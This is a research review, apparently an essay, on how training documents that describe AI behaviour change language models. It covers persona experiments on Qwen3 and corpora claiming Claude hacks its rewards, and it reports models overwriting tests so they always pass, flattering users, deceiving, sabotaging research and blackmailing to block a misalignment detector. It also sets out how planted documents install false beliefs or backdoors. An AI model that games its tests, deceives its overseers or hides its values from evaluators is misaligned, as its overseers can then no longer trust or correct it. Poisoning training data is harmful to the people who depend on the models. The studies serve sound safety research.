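In one of these experiments, Berglund and colleagues kept the chatbot documents unchanged but reduced their share of the data by mixing in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-3's pretraining data. This separates the effect of count from that of share, though only over a small range. Accuracy dropped slightly when web text made up 35% of the data. At 80%, the chatbot documents' share was a fifth of what it had been, but the total drop in accuracy was still modest. If the effect were proportional to share, it would have fallen by about four fifths.

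Both rules from the previous section predict no drop, because web pages contain nothing about Pangolin. The small decline may come from the general disturbance of training on other text, which neither rule covers. The 3,150 documents also made up a fifth of the fine-tuning set, a much larger share than they would realistically have in a pretraining corpus. Among 500 million documents, they would make up about 0.0006%.

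In another experiment, the model gave more weight to documents from a source that had been more reliable. The researchers described 60 chatbots, each in two conflicting ways, and attributed one description to a source called TechNews and the other to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also repeated one of the two descriptions without a source, which in effect confirmed it. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time if TechNews had been right about all 40, 92% if it had been right about three quarters of them, and 60% if it had been right about half.

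Both sources supplied the same number of descriptions, so the model had learned to give more weight to one of them. Slocum and colleagues found no benefit from attributing false claims to famous people and institutions, but their documents gave the model no such track record to learn from. The TechNews result concerns only what the model said about the chatbots. When the researchers tried to make the model act on the more reliable description, early results were inconclusive.

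### Descriptions against demonstrations

Nothing in the main chatbot experiments contradicted the descriptions. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, put descriptions and demonstrations in conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 24 short exchanges in which the assistant gave advice about household objects and refused to give any about body parts. The training data also contained statements about other objects and body parts, each in 200 wordings. Half of these statements went against the pattern in the exchanges. An example would be the statement that chatbots should answer questions about knees.

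The researchers then compared this model with one trained on the exchanges alone, measuring how likely each was to begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". The statements shifted the log odds by 0.58 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval ±0.36). Meinke and Evans liken this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but it multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which turns 1% into 1.8%. On either figure, the model still almost always refused. The eight held-out items had 200 wordings each, or 1,600 statements in total, so the descriptions outnumbered the demonstrations by more than 60 to 1 and still had less influence.

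That result is hard to explain by simply counting pieces of evidence. Either each exchange had far more effect than each statement, or the 200 rewordings of one sentence had little more effect than the first few would have had alone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the number of wordings stayed the same throughout.

A task about teachers gave larger effects. The demonstrations were 300 short profiles in which, for example, 80% of the teachers in European countries were men and 80% of those in African countries were women. The descriptions said that almost all teachers in a country missing from the profiles, such as Italy, were women. These descriptions shifted the log odds by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and by 0.52 in the largest, which has several hundred times as many parameters. In Llama-2, the shift was 1.46 with 7 billion parameters and 0.99 with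 13 billion. Starting from a 20% chance of a female teacher, a shift of 0.52 gives 30% and a shift of 1.46 gives 52%. A model that fully followed the descriptions would give about 90%.

Most of the effect remained in tests designed to rule out mere word association. It shrank but was usually still significant when the researchers prompted the model with a capital city instead of the country, used descriptions that named only cities, or replaced "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women". In a weather task where rainy and sunny years alternated, however, descriptions of particular years had no detectable effect (−0.01, with an interval of ±0.22).

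Meinke and Evans worried that a model might act on predictions in its pretraining documents rather than on the examples in its chat training. For instance, documents written in 2023 might predict that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, while all of the model's chat training shows it being helpful on earlier dates. Their results suggest that the examples would influence the model's behaviour in 2028 much more than the documents, at least in models of that period. Chat training normally gives an assistant a great many examples of its own conduct, so a description that contradicts them would need a strong effect to change its behaviour.

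Later research has widened the range of what models can learn in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes 2024 work by Treutlein and colleagues, in which models pieced together a concept from training examples that each contained only part of the information, then used it in new tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the opposite direction, from behaviour to description, when models they had fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. Researchers now often use tens of thousands of long, varied documents instead of single sentences about invented chatbots, and many of these documents describe a real model by name.

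### When the description is about the model itself

Berglund and colleagues use an example from philosophy to illustrate how a model could know a description without applying it to itself. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but he won't look for the medication until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

A 2026 research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, examines how strongly a chat model makes this connection. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on documents claiming that Qwen3 believes something false and giving the correct answer. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly denies that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase needs lipoic acid to work.

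The note sets out two hypotheses. In the first, the model predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say, so it should repeat the mistake when it answers as Qwen3 and avoid it when it answers as somebody else. In the second, the model is the Qwen3 character, with that character's honesty and everything the model has learned, so it should give the correct answer under any name.

For each false belief, the researchers wrote about 20,000 documents with an average length of 1,000 tokens. They added two ordinary web pages per document, so the descriptive documents made up a third of the mix. After training, they asked eight questions about Qwen3's supposed error and eight about the subject itself, each four times, and a language model graded the answers. They repeated the questions under five conditions:

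- a short system prompt saying that the model is Qwen3
- a long system prompt about Qwen3, like those in commercial products
- a short system prompt saying that the model is Claude
- an instruction to role-play Qwen3 as accurately as possible
- no system prompt

In all five conditions, the model said that Qwen3 makes the error. It made the error itself more often when the prompt named it as Qwen3, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play. In two answers that the researchers chose to show the contrast, the model answering as Qwen3 said lipoic acid was unnecessary and made up a chemical mechanism to explain why, while the model answering as Claude correctly explained what the acid does.

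The effect was weaker when the false belief could hurt someone. Nickel carbonyl is a highly toxic compound that can form at room temperature, but one set of documents said that Qwen3 thinks it forms only under industrial conditions. Under the Qwen3 prompts, the model adopted this belief less than the one about lipoic acid. It also hardly adopted false claims about diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid. When the documents said that Qwen3 thinks laundry pods are safe to eat, the model barely adopted that belief except in the role-play.

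The division between harmless and harmful beliefs was imperfect. The model barely adopted one harmless error, about haemoglobin. Another, that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, appeared as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompt. The model must have met this famous misconception in pretraining, so the new documents were not its only source.

The researchers doubt that the harmful claims were just less plausible. They suggest that the character's wish to be safe may partly cancel the prediction of what Qwen3 would say. A commenter on the note offered the simpler explanation that earlier training had strongly suppressed false and dangerous statements, and proposed testing preferences that developers have no reason to suppress, such as a favourite colour. In an existing test that comes close to this, the model read that Qwen3 uses the name "Thorne" unusually often,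 and then did so itself when the prompt identified it as Qwen3.

### Tendencies, knowledge and reasoning

The same researchers also trained the model on descriptions of its general tendencies, which are more like traits than a mistake about one enzyme is. Some documents said that Qwen3 refuses harmless questions about China. After this training, the model declined to suggest suitable gifts for a funeral in Beijing when answering as Qwen3, but gave a list when answering as Claude.

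The researchers also tried documents about reward hacking, in a small replication of the experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues. One set said that Qwen3 hacks its rewards more than other models do, and another said that it does so less. The test measured a related trait, political sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's political views), rather than reward hacking itself. With the short Qwen3 prompt, sycophancy rose after the first set and fell after the second. With the Claude prompt, it was about the same after both. But in both experiments, the results with the long Qwen3 prompt were much like those with no prompt, which is odd if the effect depends on telling the model that it is Qwen3. The researchers therefore don't regard the result as strong support for the prediction hypothesis.

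In one test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025, such as the winner of that year's Canadian election, and also that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A faithful imitation of Qwen3 would decline to answer questions about those facts. The model declined 5% of the time under the short Qwen3 prompt, 6% under the long one and 17% in the role-play, compared with 2% as Claude and 0% without a prompt. Before it had learned the facts, it declined between 36% and 56% of the time. Knowing the answer therefore affected how often the model declined much more than the description of Qwen3's knowledge did.

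The amount of training needed also depended on how the model answered. It adopted a false belief by training step 500 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned first. Testing the model only without reasoning would therefore give a threshold about six times lower than testing it with reasoning.

The result was different when the researchers put the documents into the prompt instead of the training data. The model said that Qwen3 makes the error but did not make it itself, whatever the system prompt. Refusals about China did increase, but the score was higher under the Claude prompt than under the Qwen3 prompt. The prompt could hold at most 30,000 tokens, or about 30 documents of average length, so the comparison between training and prompting is not clean. The researchers themselves call the set-up makeshift, and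 suspect that safety training teaches models not to adopt odd behaviour from a prompt.

Overall, the researchers consider the experiment a negative result. They had thought a much stronger effect plausible. The model had thoroughly learned that Qwen3 makes certain mistakes, but it made them only sometimes, and less often when they were dangerous.

### A name or an instruction?

Even the positive part of the result has another possible explanation. Developers train chat models to follow system prompts, including ones that give the model a new name and character, so "You are Qwen3" could work as an instruction to behave as the documents say Qwen3 behaves. The documents would then describe a role for the model to play without changing its self-conception. The researchers think this very plausible. The strongest effects came from the prompt that explicitly asked for role-play, which fits this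 explanation well.

They propose an experiment that could show whether an instruction in the system prompt causes the model to adopt the false beliefs. They would collect the model's answers to questions about itself under the Qwen3 prompt, then fine-tune it on those answers without the prompt, so that it identifies itself as Qwen3 by default. If it still adopted the false beliefs with no system prompt, an instruction could not be the cause.

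The condition without a system prompt already provides some evidence, because it comes closest to the model's default behaviour. In that condition, the model adopted the harmless false beliefs less than it did under the Qwen3 prompts. That could mean that the documents hardly changed its self-conception, or that the model does not firmly identify as Qwen3 without a prompt. The same uncertainty applies to the X100 model of Donnelly and colleagues. The distinction may make little practical difference to a company that always puts a system prompt in front of its model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether web documents can change an assistant that has not been told who it is.

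### Documents that describe and demonstrate

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues used documents that both describe and demonstrate a behaviour. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without becoming generally misaligned. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary as the name of a quarantine mode, and wrote documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in this mode but not outside it.

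A typical document quotes an AI assistant that tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A note then explains that the assistant would normally send this user to the emergency services and answered this way only because of the mode. For the main corpus, the researchers' instructions ruled out explainers and summaries and required at least one substantial quotation from the assistant.

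They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining data. After general chat training, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the new token in the system prompt. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no special documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Using a plain instruction to give harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning reduced risky advice more than the documents and token did, and worked about as well on the broader tests.

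What the documents said about the special mode mattered, but some of the benefit came from having such a mode at all. The researchers wrote other versions in which the mode makes the assistant relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or changes nothing. These versions also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour.

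O'Brien and colleagues also varied the amount of special text from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, or about 17,000 to 3 million documents at the corpus average of 590 tokens each. The smallest amount had little effect. The best result came at 300 million tokens, or about half a million documents, with 26% risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose to 38% and 26%. Neither a count rule nor a share rule predicts that adding documents eventually weakens the intended effect.

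A possible reason is that each document both shows misconduct and says which contexts it belongs in. Models often learn a claim better than the condition or negation attached to it, so in a very large corpus the examples may outweigh the restriction. The researchers suggest this explanation but have not tested it. They also tuned their settings to this one model. The same method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results in one with 550 billion parameters.

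Researchers don't yet have a general answer to whether descriptions or demonstrations have more effect per document. In Meinke and Evans's work, demonstrations easily outweighed descriptions when the model learned both together and was tested immediately. In the command-line experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues, stated rules survived later chat training far better than demonstrated ones, so demonstrations can have the stronger immediate effect and still fade sooner.

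### What a unique name does to the dose

The 300 descriptions of Pangolin were the only text about Pangolin that the models saw, and this remained true however many web pages the researchers added. Berglund and colleagues saw modest losses when they mixed in web text, but this gives little reason to expect that 300 documents about AI assistants in general would hold up equally well, because much of the added text would also be about AI assistants and some of it would contradict the documents.

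A unique name also has a drawback, since the model has to apply what it learned about that name to itself. The chatbot experiments put the name directly in the prompt, and scores fell to 9% or less when the prompt used an alias. In the Qwen3 experiments, 20,000 documents were enough to teach the model almost any claim about Qwen3, but much of that knowledge had no effect on its answers. For a named system, then, changing the Assistant may take many more documents than teaching the description, and more documents may not help if the model doesn't connect the named system with the Assistant.

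A unique name does not guarantee that the behaviour stays where the documents put it, either. O'Brien and colleagues defined the context by a single new token, chosen because it had no earlier associations, and kept the ordinary word "quarantine" out of their documents. Yet after the fine-tuning on risky advice, a prompt that placed the assistant in "quarantine mode", in plain English, raised the rate of such advice from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. None of these prompts had any effect before that fine-tuning. Many of the fine-tuning prompts had also mentioned a mode, so the shared phrasing may explain part of the increase.

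Documents about Claude fall between the two extremes. The name "Claude" is far more specific than "AI assistant", but unlike "Pangolin" it already has a public record, which grows with every new version of the model.

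## Training on documents that say Claude hacks its rewards

In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported training some models on documents saying that Claude hacks its rewards whenever it can, and others on documents saying that it never does. Most models in the first group then hacked their rewards more, and most in the second did so less, although the documents contained no demonstrations. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the models are now old. The smallest effective amount of text is also hard to estimate from this experiment, because the documents ran to roughly 100 million tokens, apparently with no ordinary text among them.

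### Two corpora with the same vocabulary

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both corpora from short lists of facts. According to the anti-hacking list, Claude puts the user's intent above all else and will never reward hack, Anthropic's training environments are completely secure against reward hacking, and following the user's intent is always the most efficient way to maximise reward. The pro-hacking list reverses all four claims and adds three facts that tie the pursuit of reward more closely to cheating. One of these is that a language model focused on reward will naturally converge on reward hacking. Partly because of these additions, the pro-hacking corpus has 149.9 million tokens, compared with 92.3 million in the anti-hacking corpus. Each model trained on its corpus for three epochs.

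Words related to AI and reward hacking are about equally common in the two corpora, and much more common there than in Wikipedia, so each corpus is a useful control for the other. If reading a lot about cheating were enough to make models cheat more, both corpora would have that effect. Any difference between their effects must come from what the documents claim, or possibly from the difference in corpus size.

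The documents claimed that Claude is a cheat, that Anthropic's environments are easy to exploit, and that cheating is rewarded. Any of these claims might make a model cheat more, and the documents made them together, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from a changed self-conception. The tests also measured only what the models did and how they reasoned about it, not how they described themselves.

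### Three tests for cheating

In all three tests, the researchers told the model to think in a scratchpad before answering and said the scratchpad was hidden from oversight.

The broadest test used tasks written by a language model, each with several files and a slight temptation to cheat. Each task had its own criterion for cheating, and a language model judged whether the answer met it. One task asked for a highly persuasive phone review that stressed the phone's strengths, and the criterion was whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Some criteria, such as whether a text used overly complex or pretentious language, were vague enough for an honest answer to meet them. A cheating rate of 4% on this test therefore doesn't mean that the model intended to cheat in 4% of cases.

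The political sycophancy test treats flattery as a subtle form of reward hacking. A user gives some personal background, such as being a 37-year-old liberal politician, and asks a political question with two possible answers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer after thinking in the scratchpad.

The most serious behaviour the researchers tested for was overwriting a test in Python. The model received a simple programming problem and the code that would grade its solution. A flaw in the grading code let the model replace the test with one that always passes, and comments in the code pointed this out. The researchers used a language model to find attempts and ran the code to see which succeeded.

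### What the documents changed

The researchers first gave the written tasks to models straight after document training. These models had no chat training, so the prompt included a few honest sample exchanges to show them the format. The table gives the results for the XL model, which is one of several sizes in an internal series, and for a base model from Anthropic's Haiku line. "Reward-seeking reasoning" means the model wrote in its scratchpad about maximising its reward.

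| Model and measure | Before the documents | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pro-hacking documents nearly doubled the rate of cheating, while the anti-hacking documents cut it by just over a quarter. Both effects are small compared with the behaviour the documents describe. A model that behaved as the pro-hacking documents describe would cheat at every opportunity, but even the XL model cheated on fewer than one task in ten.

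Two models in the series were exceptions. The pro-hacking documents didn't increase cheating in the L model, and the researchers don't know why. The anti-hacking documents didn't reduce cheating in the S model, perhaps because it was too weak for the test. Even before document training, 10% to 15% of its answers were off topic. But the pro-hacking documents increased reasoning about reward in every model, and more in the larger ones.

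The anti-hacking documents made the XL model cheat less, but they also increased its reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, which led some of the documents to discuss maximising reward at length.

To run all three tests on Haiku, the researchers gave it minimal post-training that rewarded only the correct answer format. The pro-hacking model cheated more on the written tasks, was more deceptive and flattered users more. The anti-hacking model cheated and flattered less than the model without documents, with no change in deception. All three models rarely tried to overwrite tests. The pro-hacking model tried in 0.09% of cases, the model without documents in 0.02% and the anti-hacking model in 0.01%. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

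Training on so much synthetic text also made the models somewhat less capable. They solved fewer of the Python problems, and scored lower in later reinforcement learning than models that weren't trained on the documents. The opposite effects of the two corpora are therefore better evidence than a comparison of either corpus with no documents.

### How many documents were enough?

Hu and colleagues tested the models at intermediate points in document training. Cheating and reward-seeking reasoning had already changed by the first test, after 16 training steps. Most of the change in cheating came within 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. Training had by then covered less than two thirds of the anti-hacking corpus and about two fifths of the pro-hacking corpus, so the second and third passes added little. With the pro-hacking documents, both measures peaked at step 64 and then fell somewhat.

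Hu and colleagues give the size of their corpora in tokens, but a later experiment makes it possible to estimate roughly how many documents they contained. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models twice on about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking. This came to about 150 million tokens across both passes, or about 1,070 per document. If Hu and colleagues' documents were of similar length, the anti-hacking corpus had about 86,000 of them and the pro-hacking corpus about 140,000. The models would have trained on about 13,000 by the first test and 55,000 by step 64.

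These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Donnelly and colleagues' documents averaged about 550 tokens, and Jose and Stastny's about 3,600. At those lengths, the first test would have come after about 26,000 or 4,000 documents, respectively. Even the lower figure is 16 times the 250 documents that installed a backdoor.

The last 90 million tokens of the pro-hacking corpus added little to the effect of the first 59 million. This early plateau doesn't show whether a few hundred documents would have done nearly as well, because the first measurement came after 16 training steps, or about 14 million tokens, and the effect before then is unknown. At 1,070 tokens each, 250 documents would fill less than a third of a single step.

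Another complication is that researchers usually change the learning rate over the course of a training run. Hu and colleagues suspect that this may explain the peak at step 64. If the rate was falling, later documents could have had less effect because each update to the model was smaller. A short run with its own schedule might also produce a different model from the one the long run had produced by the same step.

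The experiment also gives no estimate of how the documents' share of the training text changes their effect. Hu and colleagues describe no ordinary text in the document stage, so the documents presumably made up all of it. That stage also came immediately before post-training. The researchers name the volume of text as a key limitation, and add that putting all the documents together at the end of pretraining made the claims artificially prominent. They think that more capable models, which learn from fewer examples, might one day pick up such claims from ordinary pretraining data. Reward-seeking reasoning increased steadily with model size, which gives this some support because every model was trained on the same documents.

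### A smaller dose with an unintended effect

Jose and Stastny's full corpus of about 56,000 documents defending reward hacking made up half of the training mix. In an additional experiment, they reduced these documents to about 11,300, or 10% of the mix, and then to about 1,500, or 1%. They filled the rest with ordinary web pages. The total stayed at about 113,000 documents in the 10% mix and rose to about 150,000 in the 1% mix.

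Before any reinforcement learning, the model's misalignment score was above that of the original Llama model at all three doses, and slightly higher at the smaller doses than at the largest. Almost all of the increase came from one test. In this test, the model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. The original model scored close to zero on this test, while the model trained on the largest dose scored about 0.9. Without the test, the difference in the overall score almost disappeared (0.298 against 0.265). Critics have called such scenarios unrealistic.

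The number of documents fell about 38-fold and their share of the training data fell 50-fold, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does suggest that about 1,500 documents can produce as large a shift as 56,000, at least on one test that may already have been near its ceiling. But Jose and Stastny report no run on web pages alone, so it's possible that further training on raw text weakened the chat model's earlier safety training and that the documents' claims had little to do with the shift. The experiment also doesn't show whether 1,500 documents would have changed the model's opinion of reward hacking, as the full corpus did.

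### What survived post-training

Post-training for a commercial model involves much more than formatting. Hu and colleagues therefore tested two more realistic kinds of post-training on Haiku, each separately. One was supervised training on example dialogues, and the other was reinforcement learning for being helpful, honest and harmless.

All of these post-training methods removed the increase in test overwriting. They also removed the increase in deception, except in one variant of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning remained slightly more common (1.5% against 0.1%). On the written tasks, the pro-hacking models still cheated slightly more after every method, though some of the differences may be noise. The anti-hacking models still cheated less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. After supervised training on Anthropic's production data, the documents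 had no significant effect on sycophancy. After every other method, either the pro-hacking documents still increased it or the anti-hacking documents still decreased it, with no clear pattern.

Reinforcement learning generally preserved more of the documents' effect than supervised training did. According to the researchers, this is because supervised training has the model imitate someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers, which already reflect what it has read. A company that uses both in sequence would probably remove more of the effect than either did here.

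The same corpus has a clear effect if researchers test the model right after training on the documents, but little or none if they test it after supervised training on a production data set. The minimum number of documents needed for an effect therefore depends on the amount and kind of later training.

### Tendencies that return under later training

A further experiment suggests that post-training may hide the documents' effect without removing it. Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then on dialogues that taught them only to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning. The researchers then trained them with a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest solutions and technically correct cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often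 than the others.

Jose and Stastny also found, with a smaller corpus, that documents had their full effect only after later training gave the model the trait they described. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 19,000 documents, including a museum label about the supposed discovery, claiming that AI systems which hack their rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack. Afterwards, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices significantly more often than a model trained with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning.

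The same method had failed when the documents were meant to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. The number of documents needed would then depend on what the model already believes, as it does under the evidence rule. But the failed attempt used three times as many documents as the successful one and made the problem worse. A shortage of evidence would not explain that result.

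### Documents that teach the tricks

In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents about reward hacking for a different purpose. They wanted a model to discover cheating during reinforcement learning so they could see what else it would learn as a result. Their documents explained tricks for passing programming tests, such as ending the program before the test runs. The model that learned to use these tricks also became misaligned in other ways. It sabotaged research and cooperated with malicious actors.

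The researchers diluted the documents with ordinary pretraining text and compared several mixtures. Jose and Stastny report that the researchers chose a mixture in which only 1% of the documents described reward hacking, because it left misalignment low before reinforcement learning and produced a lot of it afterwards. The finding that 1% raised no misalignment by itself is therefore partly a result of how they chose the mixture. It doesn't show that 1% is generally safe, especially since Jose and Stastny's own 1% mixture did raise the misalignment score.

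Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and without dilution. Their 70,000 documents taught the models the tricks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the specific tricks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models not trained on the documents. But the trained models hardly ever used the tricks on programming problems unless the prompt encouraged them.

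Golechha and colleagues' results probably differ from Hu and colleagues' partly because Hu's documents claimed that Claude cheats, while Golechha's explained how cheating works. The experiments also used different models and tests, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the number of documents about reward hacking is not a good measure of how strongly they will instil a cheating trait. A hundred thousand texts could change what a model knows about cheating while barely changing its self-conception.

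On their own, documents about tricks significantly raised the average score on misalignment tests in two of the four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Olmo-7B and GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant change. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such increase, but they mixed their documents with other data and trained Claude, so the difference could come from the documents' share of the data, the model or the rest of the training.

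In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 without the documents, on a varied set of programming environments that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Yet neither showed more misalignment than before on questions about its character or in scenarios where it could act badly. One explanation the researchers consider is that training on the documents leads a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious persona, whereas a model trained without them may learn only separate tricks.

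If this is right, the documents in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment did more than supply information, even at 1% of the mix. But the evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny produced misalignment without any documents, by describing the tricks in the prompt during reinforcement learning. They called the tricks reward hacks, so the prompt could have supplied the concept in place of the documents. But Yudelson and Ivanov also told their model in a prompt that such behaviour is a sign of a broken, misaligned model, and it still didn't become misaligned. They used different environments and training settings, though, any of which could explain the result.

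### Why the anti-hacking documents worked

The success of Hu and colleagues' anti-hacking documents looks surprising given a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues on what they call negation neglect. Mayne's team trained three models on thousands of documents about each of six absurd claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents were written in the style of newspaper columns or Reddit comments. According to *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, a Czech news report on the study from Cdr.cz, a Qwen model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4%.

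The researchers then made a second set of documents with explicit warnings that the claims were false, and the average rate of belief was still 88.6%. *Les grands modèles de langage continuent de croire à des affirmations fausses*, a French report, gives examples of these warnings. Some were notices at the top of a document that everything below was entirely false, while others accompanied individual sentences. Repeating the warnings didn't help, and neither did labelling the documents as fiction. Naming the real winner of the race helped more, but the rate of belief was still 39.9%.

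Documents that repeatedly mentioned reward hacking to deny it did not make the models cheat more, though they should have if models ignore denials. The wording of the denials probably explains this. Cdr.cz reports that belief fell sharply when the denial was part of the claim, as in a sentence saying that Ed Sheeran did not win the race. The French report opens with that sentence as an example of a denial that failed, but the warnings it then describes are all separate from the claim.

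Hu and colleagues' anti-hacking facts have the form that worked. One fact, that Claude will never reward hack, includes the denial in the claim itself. The other three are positive statements, such as that Claude aims to fulfil the user's intent. None of the four pairs a claim that Claude cheats with an instruction to disregard it.

Mayne and colleagues also tried texts about bad behaviour by AI systems, such as deception and the pursuit of power. After training, the models behaved about equally badly whether the texts had recommended the behaviour or warned against it. This result concerns something closer to a trait than the Ed Sheeran result does. It is unclear from Cdr.cz's account whether the texts described the behaviour or demonstrated it, which matters because a warning may have little effect alongside a full example. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar in their largest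 corpus.

A small informal experiment trained a Qwen3 model on Golechha and colleagues' documents about reward hacking, with warnings added to the beginning and end saying that the content was false. The model learned about the programming tricks just as it did from the original documents, and became about as prone to cheat in later reinforcement learning. There were only two runs of each kind, and misalignment scores varied as much between random seeds as between the two sets of documents. The result is also weak evidence about whether a model would ignore a warning attached to a claim about its own character, because a programming trick works even if it is labelled false.

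Negation neglect complicates both candidate rules for traits, because each requires someone to decide which documents support a trait and which oppose it. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents on whether Claude cheats, 250 say it does and 750 quote the accusation and call it false. A human reader would count 250 as supporting the trait. If the model learned the accusation but not the denial, all 1,000 would support it. If the 750 documents instead said directly that Claude solves problems honestly, only the other 250 would support the trait.

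It is unknown how much such a warning affects belief. The small difference between 92.4% and 88.6% comes from training on thousands of documents per claim, which may have been enough to push belief close to its maximum with or without warnings. With a few hundred documents, the warnings might have made a much larger difference.

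## AI discourse as one per cent of pretraining

Hu and colleagues gave their models the documents about Claude after pretraining, apparently with no other text around them. Models normally encounter descriptions on the open web during pretraining, among a great deal of other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues studied this case by mixing documents about AI behaviour into pretraining at about one token in a hundred. They gave some models the documents only at the end, which makes their experiment the closest so far to a test of whether the number of documents describing AI matters more than their share of the training data.

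### How much text about AI a corpus already holds

To find out how ordinary writing about AI affects a model, Tice and colleagues removed it from a corpus. Their blocklist flagged documents that discuss AI in general and documents that negatively mention intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. For 500 billion tokens of web text, 9.30% is 46.5 billion tokens.

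The blocklist was broad because it was meant to leave as little text about AI as possible, so much of what it flagged probably has nothing to do with how AI systems behave.

Counting specific phrases gives a far smaller figure. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched two public pretraining corpora for phrases that report a machine's words, such as "the chatbot said". The Pile, from 2020, has about 383 billion tokens and contained 138 of these phrases. Dolma, a later corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, contained 1,415, only about one and a half times as many per token. These counts greatly underestimate the total amount of such text, because there are many other ways to describe a chatbot's behaviour. Still, the choice of measure matters: 250 new documents would be negligible beside 9.3% of a large corpus, but they would make up about 15% of the total if Dolma's 1,415 passages were the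 only other text of this kind.

Šekrst also counted first-person phrases in Dolma and in the example dialogues that turned OLMo 2, an open model, into a chat assistant. The totals below are the rates multiplied by the sizes of the two data sets. They are approximate, partly because Dolma is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual pretraining corpus.

| Phrase | Dolma, per billion tokens | Dialogues, per billion tokens | Dolma, total | Dialogues, total |
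|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | 730 | 1,740 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.09 | 6,837 | 230 | 4,460 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.69 | 508 | 1,800 | 330 |

Dolma contains about five times as many occurrences of "I am an AI" as the dialogues do, but the phrase appears in the dialogues at more than 700 times the rate. Before OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters was trained on the dialogues, 1.8% of its continuations referred to the speaker as an AI. Afterwards, 31.1% did. The number of times such a phrase appears in a model's training data is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will use it.

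That doesn't establish a rule linking the share of training data to the effect, because the dialogues differ from web text in other ways. They came last in training, and they show an assistant saying these things about itself. The format also mattered, since the rate fell from 31.1% to 7.1% when Šekrst tested the same model without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

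Tice and colleagues compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers removed everything on the blocklist and repeated the remaining text to fill the gap. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. The documents for one model described AI systems that misbehave when the stakes are high, and those for the other described AI systems that behave well.

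The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question tells the model that it is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals of the model's developers, or to the model's own values and hide this from the evaluators.

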